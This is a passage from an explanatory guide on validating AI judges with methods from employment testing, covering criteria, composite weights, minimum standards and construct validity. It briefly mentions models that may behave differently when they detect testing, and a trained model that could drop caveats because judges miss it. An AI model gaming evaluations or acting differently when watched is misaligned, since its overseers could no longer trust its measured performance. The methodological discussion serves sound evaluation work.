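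The wording quoted above comes from the EEOC's copy of the Guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to issue a final repeal in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so its version is probably still in force but may be repealed soon.

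The dispute is about discrimination law, and nobody seems to object to the advice on measurement. OPM kept its requirement that federal hiring practices relate to the job and rest on sound job analysis. SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), which strongly opposes repeal, calls job analysis and validation sound professional practice. The National Law Review article suggests that courts may still find the validation principles persuasive after a repeal. The Guidelines never covered judges of chatbots, so for an AI developer the rule has always been good advice rather than a legal requirement.

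In the example, the experts see each conversation without the judge's score, the version number or the customer's rating. They score the conversations using the company's policies rather than the judge's prompt, because a mistake in a shared prompt would affect both sets of scores.

The company also finds a problem that the wording of the Guidelines doesn't cover. It has been using the records judge to flag the worst fifth of conversations, and staff phone those customers. Without a call, 20% of the flagged customers would have come back with the same problem, compared with 10% of the others. If the calls halve the rate among flagged customers, both groups come back equally often, and the judge's scores no longer predict who comes back, even though it correctly identified the worst conversations. The company therefore uses only conversations from before the calls began.

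### Test the criterion itself

A criterion needs its own evidence of validity. Gottfredson describes validation as hypothesis testing, so before looking at the data, a team should write down what a good criterion should and should not correlate with. Lance and colleagues did something similar when they checked supervisors' views of Air Force mechanics against the mechanics' aptitude, school grades and experience.

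The company audits 600 conversations, 100 chosen at random from each of six past versions. An expert scores each conversation from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness. Customers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a quarter of the 600. The company expects both thumbs-up ratings and closed tickets to correlate with high audit scores. None of the three measures should depend much on whether the customer received a refund or on the length of the assistant's answers.

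| Correlation with | Thumbs up | Ticket stayed closed | Expert audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit | .15 | .18 | – |
| Refund given | .35 | .05 | .02 |
| Length of answers | .20 | .03 | .06 |

The thumbs do badly because their correlation with the audit rests on only 150 conversations and could plausibly be zero, while their correlation with refunds is strong. A version that gave refunds freely would therefore look excellent if judged by thumbs. Staff find that the correlation is just as strong for refunds that broke company policy, so it can't be explained only by customers being pleased to get refunds the company owed them.

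The count of reopened tickets has a flaw that is easy to fix. Many customers with an unsolved problem start a new ticket instead of reopening the old one, and the company was counting these as successes. When it counts any second contact about the same problem within a week, the measure's correlation with the audit rises from .18 to .25.

The Guidelines also call for checking that no factor unfairly alters any group's scores. The experts gave lower scores to conversations with customers who wrote in their second language. This could mean that the experts were biased, or that the assistant served those customers worse. A bilingual expert regraded 40 of the conversations and gave nearly the same scores, so worse service is the more likely explanation. Adjusting the audit scores to remove the difference would have hidden a real fault in the assistant.

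If every candidate measure had failed at this point, the company would have needed evidence other than a correlation with an outcome.

### Check whether another criterion would change the choice

If two flawed measures favour the same judge, the company can use the cheaper one. Otherwise, it has to decide which measure to trust. SIOP's teaching text on criteria points out that a predictor can improve results in one part of an organisation and harm them in another, which a study with a single criterion would miss.

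The company calculates each correlation within each version and then averages the results, to avoid mixing versions with different averages. It scores 20,000 older conversations for the measures that come from its logs.

| Criterion | Conversations | Transcript judge | Records judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 5,000 | .34 | .22 |
| No second contact | 20,000 | .08 | .16 |
| Expert audit | 600 | .31 | .46 |
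| Customer stayed for three months | 20,000 | .01 | .02 |

The figures in different rows aren't comparable. The records judge's .16 can't be read as worse than its .46, because only 12% of customers made a second contact, and a rare outcome keeps correlations low, as it did with sales on the matchmaking platform. Even with a correlation of .16, the judge scored conversations without a second contact half a standard deviation higher on average than those with one.

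Within each row, the transcript judge does better on the thumbs, while the records judge does better on the audit and the second contacts. The two are nearly equal on retention. If the judges' scores correlate .60 with each other, the .15 gap on the audit has a 95% interval from about .09 to .21, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The company can't settle the disagreement by choosing the criterion with the highest coefficient. The Guidelines warn that studying many criteria and then relying on a few of them tends to inflate validity. A judge with no validity at all has a probability of

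$$1-.95^4=.19$$

of showing a statistically significant correlation with at least one of four independent criteria. The remedies in the Guidelines are a large sample and cross-validation, which means checking the result on data that played no part in the choice.

Gottfredson holds that choosing a criterion is ultimately a judgement about how much the organisation values different kinds of performance. The company had already made that judgement when it put correct answers above pleasing the customer, and the thumbs ratings also failed their own test, so it trusts the audit. If it had valued customers' immediate satisfaction most, the thumbs ratings would have been more relevant, but the company would still have had to deal with the refunds.

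### Correct for random error only

The last step is to estimate how well each judge would correlate with the audit if the experts were perfectly consistent. A second expert grades 150 of the 600 conversations separately, and the two sets of scores correlate .60. The corrected correlations are

$$\frac{.31}{\sqrt{.60}}=.40\qquad\frac{.46}{\sqrt{.60}}=.59$$

The company uses its own reliability estimate because a borrowed one could easily be wrong, as with supervisors' ratings. If it had assumed .52, the old standard figure for supervisors, it would have calculated the records judge's correlation as .64.

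Even the local estimate is uncertain. With 150 conversations, the reliability could plausibly be anywhere from .49 to .69, which would put the corrected figure between .55 and .66. A report should give both the observed .46 and the corrected .59, and explain where the reliability of .60 came from, so that a reader who disagrees with the correction can redo it.

The company does not correct the thumbs or second contacts because it has no repeated measurement of either. It also does not correct for the effect of refunds on the thumbs, which is contamination rather than random error.

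### The decision

The company adopts the expert audit as its criterion and chooses the records judge. It keeps second contacts as a separate warning sign instead of adding them to the audit score.

The Guidelines set no minimum correlation for a hiring test, so they give no cutoff for when the judge is good enough to decide releases. They treat a test as more suitable if the correlation is higher and the criteria cover more of the important parts of the job, and they consider whether an equally valid alternative is available. By that standard, a correlation of .46 with a broad audit is respectable.

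But a release decision compares versions, and the judge might favour one version for reasons that the experts don't share. The part of the judge's scores that the audit can't account for has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-.46^2}=.89$, if the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 audited conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

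$$1.96\times .89\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}}=.25$$

None of the six past versions stands out by more than this. The company therefore lets the judge decide alone only when one version leads by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and asks the experts to compare versions that are closer. Many new versions will be this close, so the judge will save the experts less time than the company had hoped. If audits of later versions show that the judge's favouritism is usually much smaller, the company can reduce the margin.

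Security tickets need a separate rule because random samples contain few of them. The experts grade the answers to 60 extra security tickets and find 15 wrong, four of which the judge had approved. They continue to review security answers for every release.

### Documentation for AI judges

*LLJ Cards*, the documentation scheme for AI judges, has 45 questions on five cards and overlaps with much of this procedure. It also starts with the goal of the evaluation, and it warns users against letting the judge's abilities determine the study's design. It recommends a pilot study with random and difficult cases, which would have included the security tickets. It also recommends that users disclose which models and prompts they tried, which makes it easier to spot a result that is partly due to chance.

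The scheme covers the criterion in less detail. According to the scheme, users typically validate a judge by correlating its scores with a reference metric of their choice, which covers only one aspect of validity. Its example of a bad reference metric is star ratings for product reviews, which can't represent a review with mixed opinions. But none of the 45 questions is about how reliable the reference metric is, or whether the people who supplied it had seen the judge's scores. (One question is about how users validated their "evaluation criteria", but this means the qualities that the judge scores, such as coherence.) A user could therefore answer every question on the cards and still validate a judge against thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that mostly reflect refunds.

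The cards help fill gaps in psychologists' advice. A printed test stays the same until someone revises it, whereas a company can update the model behind a judge without telling its users. The cards therefore include questions about the model's version, the date of access and, for judges in changing settings, how often to evaluate the judge again. They also cover the harm that a wrong evaluation could cause and whose values the scores reflect. The support company would benefit from using these questions, since its results apply only to the judge it tested.

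### What a small team can leave out

The audit takes by far the most time. It requires 850 gradings (600 conversations, 150 second gradings, 60 security tickets and 40 bilingual checks), or about 140 hours of experts' time at ten minutes each. Everything else takes a few days, mostly spent reading tickets and finding the right records.

A small team could audit 150 conversations instead of 600. In the example, the gap of .15 between the judges would have an interval from about .02 to .28, so the team would probably still choose the right judge. But the team would have only 25 conversations from each version. The margin for letting the judge decide alone would double to about half a standard deviation, so the team could rarely rely on the judge for a release.

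The team can more easily skip the second gradings, since the correction can't change which judge ranks highest. But without them, the team might reject a decent judge whose correlation is low mainly because the experts are inconsistent.

If the team dropped the audit and relied on second contacts alone, it would miss customers who believe a wrong answer and don't come back within a week. Auditing even 30 or 40 conversations would give the team some idea of how often that happens. Second contacts do cost almost nothing, and they favoured the same judge as the audit. The shortcut for error rates in the Guidelines also gives some support for using them alone, provided the team can show that second contacts matter to its business.

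Blinding the experts only requires hiding a few columns in a spreadsheet, and writing down the decision and the intended criterion takes an afternoon. A team that skips these steps saves little work and could end up with a correlation that it helped to create.

Small teams can also look to the judge's vendor for help. The Guidelines generally call for fairness studies from large employers and test developers, because small employers rarely have enough workers for a meaningful result. A vendor could likewise publish audits from many customers. But *LLJ Cards* warns that users too often assume a judge that worked in one setting will work in another. A team that relies on a vendor's study should therefore still audit a few dozen of its own conversations.

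## Should several criteria be combined into one?

The support company chose the expert audit as its criterion and kept second contacts as a separate warning sign. It could instead have combined the two into a composite criterion, as a university does when it averages a student's grades. The average makes it easy to rank students, but it hides that one is good at chemistry and another at French.

### One score or several?

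Psychologists argued for decades about whether to combine measures of job performance into one score. *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development* (Dailey, 1990) traces the argument to Herbert Toops, who insisted in 1944 that every worker in a validation study needed "a unitary, general success score". An employer choosing between applicants will weigh the different kinds of performance against each other somehow. A formula shows the weights, but a manager who looks at separate scores may never explain how he combined them.

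In "The Dollar Criterion" (1950), Brogden and Taylor suggested money as the common unit. Suppose a support assistant saves $6 of staff time whenever it solves a problem and costs $40 whenever it grants a refund the company didn't owe. A version that solves 70 problems in 100 conversations and grants five such refunds is worth $220. One that solves 60 and grants one such refund is worth $320. The prices supply the weights, so nobody has to argue about them. But the method needs a price for everything that matters, and many measures of success don't have one. If the assistant reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the company can estimate its own legal costs, but those don't measure the harm to the customer.

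Opponents of composites, including Robert Guion in 1961 and Marvin Dunnette in 1963, held that job performance has several dimensions and that a sum conceals which of them a test predicts. A correlation of .30 with the sum of two unrelated measures could mean that the test correlates .21 with each, or .42 with one and zero with the other. Edwin Ghiselli went further and denied that even the simplest jobs had a general factor of performance for a composite to measure. Raymond Cattell compared composites to adding up men and bottles of beer, which gives the same total for two men with ten bottles as for ten men with two. As early as 1926, *Procedures in employment psychology* had advised investigators with several criteria to correlate their tests with each one separately.

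Dailey's own data show what a composite can hide. The subjects, 157 bank tellers, took a 30-question test on handling money and giving change. Their employers then recorded five measures of how well they did this at work, and six experienced supervisors divided 100 points among the measures by relevance. In the table, a positive correlation means that tellers with higher test scores did better.

| Measure | Correlation with the test | Supervisors' weight |
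|---|---|---|
| Number of cash errors | .14 | 32 |
| Total cash shortages | −.05 | 21 |
| Total cash overages | −.02 | 20 |
| Customer complaints | .11 | 14 |
| Supervisor's rating | .27 | 13 |

Only the test's correlation with the supervisor's rating was statistically significant. The test also correlated .66 with a test of general mental ability, so Dailey suspects that supervisors rated how intelligent a teller seemed rather than how well the teller gave change. That explanation is speculative, but Dailey would have had little reason to consider it if the study had reported only a composite.

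The case against composites is weaker when the measures overlap strongly. Guion accepted combining highly correlated measures because they would mostly reflect the same behaviour. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, note that different aspects of performance tend to correlate positively, which suggests a general factor. But some of that overlap may be halo, because so many measures of performance are ratings.

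In 1971, Schmidt and Kaplan observed that the two sides wanted different things from a validation study. Supporters of composites wanted to make better decisions, and their opponents wanted to understand what the test was predicting. Schmidt and Kaplan therefore recommended that investigators both correlate the test with each measure separately, to understand what it predicts, and weight the measures into a composite, to make decisions. The composite should represent value to the organisation, so low correlations between its parts are not a reason to reject it.

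Dailey cites another psychologist, Smith, who was not satisfied and thought the choice should depend on the purpose. An employer who wants good all-round workers would use a composite, and one with a specific need would use separate criteria. But Schmidt and Kaplan's advice suits a developer who has to pick one judge. The developer will trade the outcomes off against each other even without written weights, and writing the weights down at least lets other people dispute them.

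### How weights change the result

The Marine Corps gave its riflemen a total score with three parts. A core of 12 kinds of task counted for 60%, live firing with a rifle for 25% and supplementary tasks for 15%. Experts set the weights by judging how important each task was to the job. Land navigation had one of the two largest weights in the core, but only about 8% of the total.

Even so, navigation correlated .64 with the total score, almost as highly as live firing did (.66). One reason is that navigation scores were more reliable (.73, against .45 for live firing). A measure's weight in the formula is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the total.

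The Marines' aptitude score correlated much better with navigation (.51) than with live firing (.13). The National Research Council points out that giving more weight to navigation would be expected to raise the validity of the enlistment tests, and giving more to live firing would lower it. If a composite contained only these two tasks, and they correlated .20 with each other, changing only the weights would move the aptitude score's validity from .50, with 80% on navigation, to .24, with 80% on live firing.

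The Council did not suggest that the Marines change their weights, and a higher coefficient would have been a bad reason to do so. A weight reflects how much a task matters to the organisation, although it also has a statistical effect on every test the organisation validates.

The same thing can reverse the choice between two AI judges. Suppose that a developer cares about task success and harm avoidance, and that the two measures are uncorrelated and on standard scales with a variance of 1. Judge P correlates .60 with success and .10 with harm avoidance. Judge Q correlates .35 and .45. If success gets a share $w$ of the weight and harm avoidance gets the rest, a judge's correlation with the composite is

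$$\frac{w\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{harm}}}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

| Weight on success | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | .24 | .52 |
| 50% | .49 | .57 |
| 58% | .55 | .55 |
| 80% | .61 | .45 |

The denominator is the same for both judges, so they tie when $.60w+.10(1-w)=.35w+.45(1-w)$, which gives $w=.35/.60$, or about 58%. Q is better below that weight and P above it. (These are weights on outcomes. The weights on the dimensions in a judge's own rubric, which the matchmaking researchers changed, are a separate choice.)

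A team that can't agree on an exact weight may still agree that it should be well above or well below 58%. If the team thinks it is close to 58%, the choice matters little, because the two judges are then almost equally good. The 58% figure is itself an estimate. If Q's correlation with harm avoidance were .35 instead of .45, the judges would tie at 50%. If one judge had been better on both measures, it would have come out ahead under any positive weights, and the team would not have needed to agree on them.

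The team may also be able to use both judges. If P's and Q's scores are related only because both judges detect something of the two outcomes, the average of their scores correlates .67 with the composite, whether success gets 50% of the weight or 80%. This is higher than the correlation for either judge alone. If the judges share enough other habits for their scores to correlate .60, the average correlates .59 with the composite under either weighting, which is a little better than Q at equal weights and a little worse than P at 80%. Murphy (2023), in *Interpreting validity evidence*, argues more generally that psychologists should stop looking for the single best predictor and ask which combination of tests suits an organisation's purposes. The values of the people who use the test should also help to set the weights on the outcomes.

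Weighting can greatly change the validity of even a whole battery of tests. Murphy and Shiarella (1997), in *Implications of the multidimensional nature of job performance*, simulated batteries of ability and personality tests. They defined job performance as a mixture of doing one's own tasks well and being a good colleague. As the weights on the tests and on the two kinds of performance varied, 95% of the validities fell between .20 and .78. The weights on performance alone accounted for 34% of the variation. An employer who uses a validity coefficient from another company is therefore also accepting how that company weighted the different kinds of performance.

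### Choosing the weights

Giving raw scores equal weights favors the criterion whose scores vary more, so the result depends on the units. Suppose the developer scores success and harm avoidance out of 100. The standard deviation is 20 points for success but only 2 for harm avoidance, because nearly every output is harmless. Adding the raw scores gives success 91% of the effective weight, and P beats Q by .61 to .39. *Procedures in employment psychology* warned investigators to adjust their measures before averaging them for this reason.

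Equal weights can also count the same thing twice. In the bank study, cash shortages and cash overages correlated .94, so a composite that weights all five measures equally gives two fifths of its weight to what is nearly a single measure. A developer who adds up scores on three coding benchmarks and one safety benchmark likewise counts coding three times, perhaps without noticing.

In 1953 Nagle reviewed several statistical methods for choosing weights and concluded that experts' judgement was the only defensible basis, since relevance is a matter of judgement. Weighting measures by their reliability, for example, favours whatever is easiest to measure consistently. Another method picks the weights that give the highest correlation with the predictor, which Nagle considered backwards. For judge P, this would put 86% of the weight on task success because P is so bad at detecting harm.

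Dailey tried four sets of weights on the bank tellers. The test's validity was .16 with equal weights and .13 with the supervisors' weights. It was .03 when the measures with the most overlap got the most weight, and .22 when those with the least overlap did. With 157 tellers, the gap between .03 and .22 is only about two standard errors, so some of it could be chance. In the composite that gave .22, about 80% of the weight went to complaints and supervisors' ratings, the two measures that the supervisors had considered least relevant. Dailey points out that someone with a test to sell might be tempted to report only that figure. Fixing the weights before calculating any correlations guards against this.

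### Does combining criteria improve prediction?

A composite criterion doesn't reliably give higher validity coefficients than its parts. Hodge (2010), in *Issues In Validity Generalization The Criterion Problem*, studied 378 employees of a large international financial institution, using ratings of their current performance and their likely future performance as the two criteria. The tests predicted the single ratings as well as the combined one, or better, although Hodge had expected combining them to reduce the effects of contamination and deficiency.

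*The development of a criterion composite for sales success* (1979) found the opposite. Its composite of first-year success was more predictable than either single criterion, length of service or productivity adjusted for length of service.

The two results are compatible, because averaging has two effects. It cancels some of the random error in each measure, which raises the coefficient, but it also mixes in things that the test may not predict. If the two measures have equal weight and correlate $r_{12}$ with each other, a test that correlates $r_1$ and $r_2$ with them will correlate with the composite at

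$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r_{12})}}$$

Suppose that two ratings correlate .60 and a test correlates .30 with one of them. The test will correlate above .30 with a composite of the two only if it correlates at least .24 with the other rating.

Neither result helps much in deciding whether to use a composite. If a developer adds harm avoidance to a criterion of task success, every judge's coefficient may well fall, because harm is harder to detect. The new criterion would still be better if the developer cares about harm.

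### What people can do and what they will do

Two measures of the same task can also differ because one captures people's best work and the other their usual work. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli called these maximum and typical performance. People perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up for a short time. Under those conditions almost everyone tries hard, so differences in performance mainly reflect ability. Over an ordinary month at work, differences in effort matter as well.

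In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation with 138 people who spent 90 minutes looking up prices on two hardware retailers' websites. The task was deliberately dull, and eight other participants quit before the end. Under maximum-performance conditions, people put in more effort, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on how hard each person tried. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, estimated the correlation between the two kinds of performance at only .42.

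Employers usually test applicants under conditions that elicit maximum performance and then validate the test against typical performance. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, suggest that this mismatch partly explains why hiring tests rarely have validities above about .50.

Developers risk a different mistake if they validate a judge on outputs from short, closely watched tasks and then use it on everything a model does. A language model doesn't get bored, so the human explanation doesn't carry over directly. But a benchmark typically sets a clear task and allows plenty of computing time, whereas in ordinary use requests are vague, the company may limit computing to save money, and a small mistake can spoil hours of later work. Some models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A judge that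 recognises skill well could score highly on the benchmark and still miss the carelessness that causes most of the problems in use.

If benchmark and typical performance also correlated at .42 for models, a judge's scores would have to correlate above .91 with benchmark performance to guarantee a positive correlation with typical performance, because the squares of those two correlations must add up to more than 1. The actual correlation between benchmark and typical performance for models could be much higher or lower than .42, and it probably depends on the task. A developer can avoid relying on it by taking the validation sample from logs of ordinary use, including long sessions.

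The judge also needs to be validated under the conditions in which it will normally run. If a team validates it on 300 outputs with a long reasoning budget and then runs it on millions with a short one, the validity coefficient describes the judge's maximum performance rather than its typical performance.

Maximum performance is sometimes the right criterion. The designers of the military's hands-on tests chose it deliberately, and a developer who wants to know whether a model can do a dangerous task should also test it at its best.

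### Early and late outcomes

Ghiselli also observed in the 1950s that criteria can change over time. Cascio and Aguinis describe a later study by Deadrick and Madigan, who collected weekly output figures from sewing machine operators doing routine work in a stable setting. The correlation between performance in any two months fell as the months got further apart, so the best operators in the first month were not always the best in the fifth. If every operator had improved by the same amount, the correlations would have stayed the same.

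A fixed version of an AI model doesn't gain experience as an operator does, but its results can still change as users learn what to ask it. Some consequences of an output also take months to appear. Code that passes its tests today may be hard to modify next year. In the matchmaking study, many of the parents who bought the service later lost trust in it.

Suppose a judge's scores correlate .40 with whether users accept a piece of code in the first week, and acceptance correlates .50 with whether the code still works well after six months. If the scores contain no other information about whether the code will still work well, their correlation with the later outcome is $.40\times .50=.20$. Another judge that detects hard-to-maintain code could predict the six-month outcome better, even if it predicts acceptance less well.

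Adding the two outcomes together would force the developer to wait six months for every decision. A more practical approach is to use the early outcome for decisions and follow up a sample of outputs to see whether the late outcome would have favoured the same judge. The 1979 study of sales success similarly used salespeople's first-month sales as a further predictor of success over the whole first year, rather than as the measure of success. Cascio and Aguinis note that stable aspects of performance are easier to predict than changeable ones. A developer who keeps only the outcomes that judges predict well may therefore keep those that change least, which are not necessarily the most important.

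### When to set a minimum instead

In a weighted sum, a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. With 80% of the weight on success and 20% on harm avoidance, a version two standard deviations above average on success and two below average on harm avoidance scores 1.2. A version one standard deviation above average on success and average on harm avoidance scores 0.8. Ranking the first version higher is wrong if it helps people make poison.

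Even if harm avoidance gets more weight in a combined score, a sufficiently helpful version could still make up for harm with a high helpfulness score. A minimum standard for harm avoidance prevents this. One example is the rule that capped the scores of matchmaking consultants who kept selling after three refusals.

A minimum makes most sense when success on other criteria could not make up for a failure, or when improvement beyond a certain point is worth little. A weight is better for faults such as wordiness or a slightly brusque tone, because a very helpful answer can reasonably make up for them and a strict cutoff would treat two nearly identical answers quite differently. A developer can also use both, rejecting every version that falls below the minimum and ranking the rest on a weighted composite.

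Someone still has to set the minimum, and checking whether a version meets it takes a lot of data if the failure is rare. A version that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing none in 300 test conversations ($.99^{300}=.05$). A team that wants to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1% therefore needs at least 300 conversations with no failures.

A validity coefficient is also the wrong statistic for a judge used to enforce a minimum standard. Judge Q's correlation with harm avoidance is .45, which would be respectable for a hiring test. Suppose that the worst 5% of outputs are unacceptable and that both measures are normally distributed. If Q rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of outputs, it will catch only about a fifth of the unacceptable ones. If it rejects the lowest 20%, it will catch just over half, and most of what it rejects will be acceptable. The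 developer needs to know how many unacceptable outputs a judge misses and how many acceptable ones it blocks, and will probably need a separate judge for detecting harm.

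## Can a judge be validated when no good criterion exists?

The support company had an expert audit, but a developer whose judge scores personal advice may have nothing comparable. Users give flattering advice high ratings, careful raters can reasonably disagree about the same answer, and it may take years to find out whether someone should have left a job.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that human ratings may themselves be invalid, so they can't be assumed to supply the missing criterion. One of its examples is SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated for fluency and other qualities. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies compared AI judges with these ratings but had the judges use other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study gave the judge no definition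 of fluency, and another made up its own. Because the people and the judges were given different tasks, a correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

### A network of predictions

Psychologists who write personality tests have long had this problem, because no later event settles how anxious someone is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called attributes that researchers can't observe directly, such as anxiety, "constructs". They proposed that when no criterion fully captures a construct, researchers should predict what a good measure of it would and would not be related to, and then test those predictions.

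In their invented example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. In further studies, the test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible. A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, so this last result counts against the ambition explanation.

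A developer could do the same for the advice judge by predicting how its scores should change when an answer changes. A rival explanation for the scores might be that the judge rewards a confident, agreeable style.

| Change to the answer | If the judge recognises good advice | If it rewards confident, agreeable style |
|---|---|---|
| Put the paragraphs in another order | Same score | Same score |
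| Remove a warning to see a doctor | Lower | Same or higher |
| Replace "this may help" with "this will help" | Lower | Higher |
| Add praise for the user's decision | Same or lower | Higher |

Both explanations predict the first result, so a developer who tested only that could not tell which is right. *Test Validation for Scientific Understanding* (1988) recommends a similar approach for hiring tests. It pairs narrow predictors with specific areas of job performance to find out whether a test works and why.

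The predictions only have to hold roughly. Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. Cronbach and Meehl note that finding no difference would have seriously challenged the scale, but a perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because the attitudes of the two groups should overlap. Similarly, a judge should score answers by experienced counsellors higher on average than answers by untrained volunteers, but not every time.

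In 1989 Binning and Barrett applied this way of thinking to hiring. An employer wants to infer future job behaviour from a test score. Sackett, Putka and McCloy call this the predictive inference in *The Concept of Validity and the Process of Validation*. Binning and Barrett argued that nobody can test this inference directly, because job performance in full is itself a construct. An employer can support it by showing either that the test correlates with a criterion and the criterion reflects performance, or that the test measures some ability and the job requires it.

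On this view, a validity coefficient is one link in a network of evidence, and it proves little without evidence that the criterion is relevant. A developer with a weak criterion should still report the correlation but will need other evidence for most of the argument.

### Why some psychologists insisted on outcomes

Cronbach and Meehl quote several psychologists who disagreed with them. Anastasi called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. Spiker and McCandless preferred to list how strongly a test predicts each outcome of interest, without interpreting what it measures.

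Their position has a practical advantage, because a network of predictions can be coherent and still be useless. The predictions in the table come from the developer's theory of good advice. If people ignore warnings to see a doctor, a judge could behave as predicted and still fail to identify advice that helps anyone.

Adding more tests to the network won't necessarily help. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical benchmark of machine intelligence whose creators defend it by showing that models with high scores on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on theirs. But if the older benchmarks mostly reflect how much computing power went into training each model, the new one may too.

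Cronbach and Meehl thought outcomes belonged in the network, but that no single outcome had to decide whether a test was valid. Early thermometers seemed useful because their readings matched people's sense of hot and cold. People came to trust thermometers over their own sense because different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature, and a theory explained why heat makes mercury expand. Likewise, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists looked for an explanation in the child's personality or the teachers' bias.

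These examples partly support the other side, since both instruments started with a link to an imperfect criterion. Cronbach and Meehl write that psychologists would have discarded Binet's scale if it hadn't agreed with teachers. The thermometer also had far better supporting evidence than any AI judge. So a judge with no connection to any outcome has weak support, even if it fits the predictions well. The developer of the advice judge could ask a few hundred users after three months whether they regretted following the advice. Their answers would be too crude to choose between two similar judges, but if users regretted the highest-scoring advice most often, the developer should doubt the judge.

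### Changing one thing at a time

Developers can test many predictions more directly than psychologists can, because they can delete one word from an answer and leave everything else the same. Psychologists have no way to make an applicant slightly less conscientious without changing anything else. Developers can also have a judge score the same answer again with no memory of the first scoring, whereas an applicant who retakes a test may remember the questions.

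Controlled changes suit a stricter definition of validity, which the psychometrician Denny Borsboom has defended. He holds that a measure is valid if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. *Measurement to Meaning* cites him as a dissenter from the more common view that validity also depends on how people interpret and use the scores.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A language model edited the claims. Some edits made a claim broader, for example by changing "some" to "all", or stronger, for example by removing "may". Other edits changed only the formatting, clause order or formality.

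Three people then compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. The researchers used an edit only if most of them saw the intended effect. Their majority judgment is still a criterion, but people can agree on it more easily than on a quality score. People who disagree about how good a claim is can usually agree that deleting "may" makes it stronger. On average, two annotators gave the same answer 85% of the time.

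The researchers had first used a language model for this check. It rejected all 12 strengthened claims in one batch, each time with the explanation that something had changed but the change didn't matter. If they had kept only the edits that this model accepted, the judges would probably have looked more sensitive than they were.

The judges graded each sentence, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cutoff for each judge. They chose cutoffs at which at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same when only the wording changed.

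| Judge | Verdict stayed the same when only wording changed | Verdict changed when meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .917 | .561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | .906 | .447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | .968 | .408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | .958 | .309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | .906 | .245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | .979 | .168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .979 | .093 |
| **Average** | **.945** | **.319** |

The two most stable judges also detected the fewest changes in meaning. A judge can be perfectly stable just by giving every sentence the same verdict. A developer who tested only for unwanted sensitivity to wording would have chosen Llama 4 Scout over Claude Haiku 4.5, which detected six times as many changes in meaning.

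The judges detected edits that broadened a claim (.383) more often than edits that strengthened one (.262), and they did worst when an edit removed a word such as "may" (.210). If a developer used one of these judges as a reward model, the trained model could drop its caveats with little risk of a lower score.

The average of .319 probably understates how much the judges detected, because a judge could lower its grade without crossing the cutoff. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the best current judges may do better. The paper reports results from four domains but doesn't name them, and all the edits it describes are to scientific claims.

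The average of .945 may be too high. The researchers had planned two further kinds of rewording that made sentences longer, but left them out because the annotators couldn't agree whether they preserved the meaning. One of the three thought that changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles" altered the claim. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the judges favour longer text.

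### Consistent judges can still be biased

Judges should also give the same verdict when a developer swaps the order of two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges on three benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of .992, but one position won about 69% of its comparisons when each should have won half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of .988 and favoured one position about 63% of the time. Their bias contributed to their reliability, since a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict whenever the same comparison is repeated.

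Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' rankings on different benchmarks. If being a good judge were a single skill, the rankings should be similar. But Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the standard is people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where it is objective correctness. Across all 21 judges, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only about .51. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, because the judges' MT-Bench results were close together. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the models that offer it, so the rankings might differ in normal use.

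Even so, the results are a good reason to validate a judge for specific claims rather than in general. *Measurement to Meaning* recommends stating the exact claim first, because a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurements. "This judge can tell which of two maths solutions is correct" is much easier to support than "this judge recognises good answers".

### Do methods from human testing carry over?

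Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating a model's results on human tests as measurements of human traits. One of their examples is a personality questionnaire on which English-speaking adults average between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, depending on the trait. It balances opposite statements, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet". A model that strongly agrees with everything therefore scores 3, close to the average person, even though its answers contradict each other.

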